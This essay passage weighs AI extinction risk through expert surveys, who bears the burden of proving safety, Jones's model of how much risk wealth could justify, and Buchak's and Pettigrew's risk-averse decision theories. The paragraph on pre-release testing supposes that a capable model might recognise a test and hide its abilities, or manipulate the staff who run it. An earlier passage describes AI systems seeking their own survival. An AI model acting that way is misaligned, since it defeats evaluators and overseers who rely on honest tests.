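Superintelligence has no accident record, so estimates of its risk come from judgement. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

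The choice between the median and the mean matters because, if the bad outcome meant that everyone died, the median would imply 400 million expected deaths and the mean about 1.3 billion. Even the median of 5%, spread evenly over 50 years, is 0.1% a year, or 2,000 times the American target for the risk to people living near a nuclear reactor.

These answers are now out of date, because AI has advanced enormously since 2023. More recent studies show how divided people are but don't give a new average for the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. Individual estimates range from nearly zero (computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99% (AI safety researcher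 Roman Yampolskiy).

Field found that the least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. Only 21% of the sample had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Ignorance may make people complacent, but worried people are also more likely to read about the subject.

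Estimates of the risk can also change quickly. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares polled 89 people before and after an event at Harvard, where Soares presented his case that superintelligence would kill everyone. In about an hour, the median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, and most were not AI experts, so the poll is weak evidence about the true risk, but it suggests that many people are not firmly committed to their estimates.

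The people building these systems offer little reassurance. Häggström notes that Amodei put the risk at 10% to 25% in 2023. Company leaders have an interest in appearing safe, though a critic might suspect them of exaggerating the risk to make their products sound powerful. Aaronson's 2% limit would rule out a risk as large as Amodei's estimate, unless AI removed other risks at least as large.

### Who has to prove safety

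Suppose that the legal limit on risk is 1%, and that respectable experts put the risk from a new system anywhere between 0.01% and 20%. The burden of proof then decides whether the system can launch. The developer can't launch it if the developer must prove that the risk is below the limit, but on the same evidence, opponents can't stop the launch if they must prove that the risk is above the limit.

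Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that the risk is small before release. Drug companies and aircraft makers already work under similar rules. A developer knows more about its system than outsiders do, and it chooses whether to create the danger. Some patients may die during a mistaken delay, but the delay can be ended, whereas nobody could correct a mistaken launch that killed everyone.

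Hudson Institute's *Technological innovation mistakes of omission and commission* objects that high standards of proof would stop many important projects from starting. Nobody can trace all the effects of a complex invention beforehand. The early makers of electric motors, for instance, could not have predicted everything that cheap power would do to cities and jobs. But a regulator can ask for strong evidence on whether an AI system could kill everyone without demanding a forecast of all its social effects.

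Even that may be impossible at present. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but Häggström thinks the tests can't provide the necessary assurance. Testers can try only a tiny share of the situations a model will meet. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testing also requires staff to run the model and interact with it, which is risky if it is good at manipulating people. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 said the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own, and called for more research. OpenAI released the model anyway, and no such disaster followed.

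When a calculated risk is very low, people should also ask how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Slovic and colleagues report that the physicist John Holdren raised this problem about nuclear power. Suppose a company calculates a one-in-a-billion chance that its system will cause extinction, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious error and the real risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the company's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible error.

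Experts tend to underestimate what they have left out. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was the cause. When the experimenters removed several major causes from the diagram, the share that people gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics did almost as badly despite their years of experience with cars, and nobody has any experience with superintelligence.

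If developers can't meet the standard, putting the burden of proof on them amounts to a ban until the science improves. Supporters can accept a ban on systems that might kill everyone, but they would find it harder to justify one on modest medical tools, where errors are limited and people can learn from them. The standard of proof should depend on how bad and how lasting a mistake could be.

### How much extinction risk wealth could justify

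Even people who agreed on the probability of catastrophe could disagree about what would make the risk worth taking. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines a planner who wants to maximize expected well-being and can use AI to make the economy grow by 10% a year. Each year of use also carries a small chance of extinction. The planner can stop at any time and keep the wealth gained so far.

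How much risk is acceptable depends mostly on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so a billionaire gains as much from doubling her spending as a shop assistant does. If γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

Jones sets the value of a year of life at $250,000, based on what people accept in return for small risks of death. Average American consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Let *v* be this ratio, *g* the growth rate and δ (delta) the yearly risk of extinction. Using AI for another year costs δ × *v* in expected life and gains *g* in consumption. The planner should continue as long as

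δ × *v* < *g*.

At a yearly risk of 1%, the condition holds until *v* reaches 10. People value their lives more as they get richer, so *v* eventually rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ.

| γ | Best time to use AI at 1% risk a year | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Best choice at 2% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | Don't use it |
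| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | Don't use it |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | Don't use it |

When γ is 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to make the survivors 55 times richer. When γ is 2, she stops after less than five years. If the yearly risk is 2%, she never starts, because δ × *v* is then 12%, which exceeds the 10% growth rate. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration.

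The case where γ is 2 shows why great wealth may justify so little danger. If today's consumption counts as 1, a person's yearly well-being in the model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is her consumption and death counts as zero. Her well-being is 6 today. Doubling her consumption would raise it to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. If the alternative were to stay at today's level forever, she should accept at most a one in seven (14%) risk of death, even for infinite wealth. Ordinary growth would make her richer anyway, which lowers the limit further.

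In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. AI raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite immediately, and it may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

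| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than infinite wealth does once γ is 2 or more. The model discounts the future by 1% a year on top of a 1% death rate, so halving the death rate reduces the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%. A steady stream of well-being is then worth a third more, which alone would justify an extinction risk of up to 25%. Extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because they are measured in the same units as the years that extinction would take away. Bostrom's 97% limit also depends mainly on longer lives.

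In this model, caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only infinite wealth and γ is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when the planner discounts the future less, because extinction would destroy more of what she values. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because lower mortality keeps adding people and years to the future and she now gives nearly all of them full weight.

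That result seems to contradict Bostrom's older case for safety before speed, although both count future lives. The difference is that Jones's planner must either accept the risk now or give up the longer lives forever. Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further, and that his calculations would apply then. He also leaves out spending on safety.

The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower his limits on acceptable risk. The model also doesn't consider whether people consent to the risk.

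People with different incomes would also make different choices. Suppose γ is 2 and people are offered a 10% gain in return for a 2% yearly risk. An American with average consumption values a year of life at six times her consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 12% and she would refuse. Someone who spends half as much values it at only 2.5 times his own consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 5% and he would accept. Both are reasoning correctly about their own lives, but the average hides their disagreement. It would be unfair to endanger everyone else because the poorer man is willing to gamble, or to make him wait because richer people are comfortable.

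### Whether a decision-maker may use her own tolerance for risk

It would be wrong for a surgeon who enjoys skydiving to choose a riskier operation for an unconscious patient just because he would choose it for himself. Similarly, 2% is the risk Aaronson would accept, but an AI company needs a reason to apply such a figure to people who have never said what risk they would accept.

In "Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance" (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we know, we should use that attitude. If we don't know it, we should choose as if the person had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak reasons that exposing people to a gamble they would have refused is harder to justify to them than sparing them one they would have taken.

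Buchak doesn't identify caution with γ. In standard decision theory, a person turns down a fair bet only because the things she might win matter less to her than the things she might lose. Buchak thinks that a rational person can also care about the spread of possible outcomes, and give extra weight to how badly things might go. For a gamble with two outcomes, where *p* is the probability of the better one, its value is

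value of the worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (value of the better outcome − value of the worse outcome).

The function *r* describes her attitude. If *r*(*p*) is *p*, she values a gamble at its expected value. If *r*(*p*) is *p*<sup>2</sup>, she is cautious. Suppose a doctor must choose between a treatment that gives an unconscious patient ten more good years for certain and one that has a 60% chance of giving 20 and otherwise gives none. The risky treatment has an expected value of 12 years. A patient with the cautious attitude would value it at 0.6<sup>2</sup> × 20, or 7.2 years, and would prefer the certain ten. On Buchak's principle, if that attitude is reasonable and the doctor knows nothing about the patient's own, he should choose the safe treatment.

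The same attitude would halve the acceptable risk of extinction, from 4.8% to 2.4%, in the gamble that could add two years to everyone's remaining 40. It makes much less difference when the possible gain is huge. Bostrom's limit for a launch that could extend life to 1,400 years falls only from 97% to 83%. Someone who finds 83% absurd probably objects to counting only years of life, or to gambling with people who have not agreed, and a more cautious attitude to risk will not address those objections.

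Defenders of expected value reply that caution on behalf of many people can leave them worse off on average. Suppose the doctor is choosing a policy for a million patients whose results are independent. The safe treatment gives them 10 million years of life in total, and the risky one almost certainly gives about 12 million. If he chooses the safe one for each patient because she might be cautious, he gives up about two million years of life. Buchak can answer that each patient has only one life, and that other people's extra years don't compensate those who die. The objection also has little force against caution about AI, because if a launch kills everyone or no one, the results can't average out across people.

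The principle also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which attitudes to risk are reasonable. A person who would reject any chance of death could never cross a road, so her attitude presumably doesn't count. But there is no obvious point at which caution becomes unreasonable, and in a decision for eight billion people, a slightly different cutoff could stop the project. This is a milder form of the veto problem. Overruling the most cautious reasonable people would expose them to a danger they reject, but following them may deny a dying patient a treatment she would have accepted the risk to get.

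It is also not always clear which choice is the cautious one. The dying patient will almost certainly die without the treatment, so a risky cure may be her safest option. If humanity faced a 30% chance of extinction from other causes, a launch would cut this to 10%, and nothing else were at stake, even very cautious people should favour launching. Caution is a reason against launching only if waiting is safer, and many of the arguments about AI are about whether it is.

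### When caution seems to favour extinction

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory against longtermists in "Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?" Preventing extinction makes a long and happy future more likely, but it also leaves open a long and miserable one. Someone who maximises expected value will accept that risk if the happy future is sufficiently more likely, but someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may not, because the miserable future, an s-risk, is worse than extinction.

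Suppose that extinction has a value of zero, and that humanity's survival could lead to one of three futures.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Vast happiness | 2% | 1,000 |
| An ordinary future, tiny by comparison | 97.5% | About 0 |
| Vast misery | 0.5% | −1,000 |

The happy future is four times as likely as the miserable one, and the expected value of survival is 20 − 5, or 15. Extinction is worth 0, so survival is better on expected value alone. A cautious person with *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup> starts from the worst outcome, −1,000, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the square of its probability. The 99.5% chance of avoiding misery counts as about 99% and adds 990. The 2% chance of vast happiness counts as only 0.04% and adds 0.4. The total is about −9.6, so she should prefer extinction.

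Pettigrew also argues that morality requires a cautious rule when we choose for others. Together, these claims imply that longtermists should hasten extinction. He presents this as a challenge to longtermism, not as a recommendation.

One reply is that the result depends on numbers nobody knows. If the chance of vast misery were 0.01% instead of 0.5%, the same cautious person would give survival a value of about 0.2 and prefer it to extinction. Small changes in a wild guess would reverse the advice. That is a good reason not to act on the argument, but longtermists can't rely on it too heavily, because their own case also depends on guesses about the far future.

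It is also unclear whose caution the calculation represents. Buchak's principle is a rule for choosing on behalf of a person who might end up better or worse off. As Knutsson pointed out, the happy future and the miserable one would mostly contain different people, so those people don't face a gamble between the two. The people alive now do face a gamble, and because dying next year is close to the worst thing that could happen to most of them, caution on their behalf is a reason to prevent extinction. A longtermist who simply adds up well-being across different people can't easily use this reply, because it depends on the separateness of persons.

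People who believe in a right against risk can condemn hastening extinction, just as they condemn Smart's ruler, but that right doesn't imply that anyone should work to prevent a natural extinction. To argue for preventing it, longtermists could point out that people who survive can still try to make the future better, whereas extinction would end that chance. If work on preventing cruelty cut the chance of vast misery from 0.5% to 0.01%, cautious people would favour survival.

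Replacing the cautious rule with expected value would also avoid Pettigrew's conclusion, but it would again commit us to the double-or-nothing bets that almost certainly end in extinction. His argument does not excuse an AI company for risking extinction, because a successful launch may make possible enormous populations that could suffer. Someone who fears misery more than extinction therefore still has a reason to want the company to wait.
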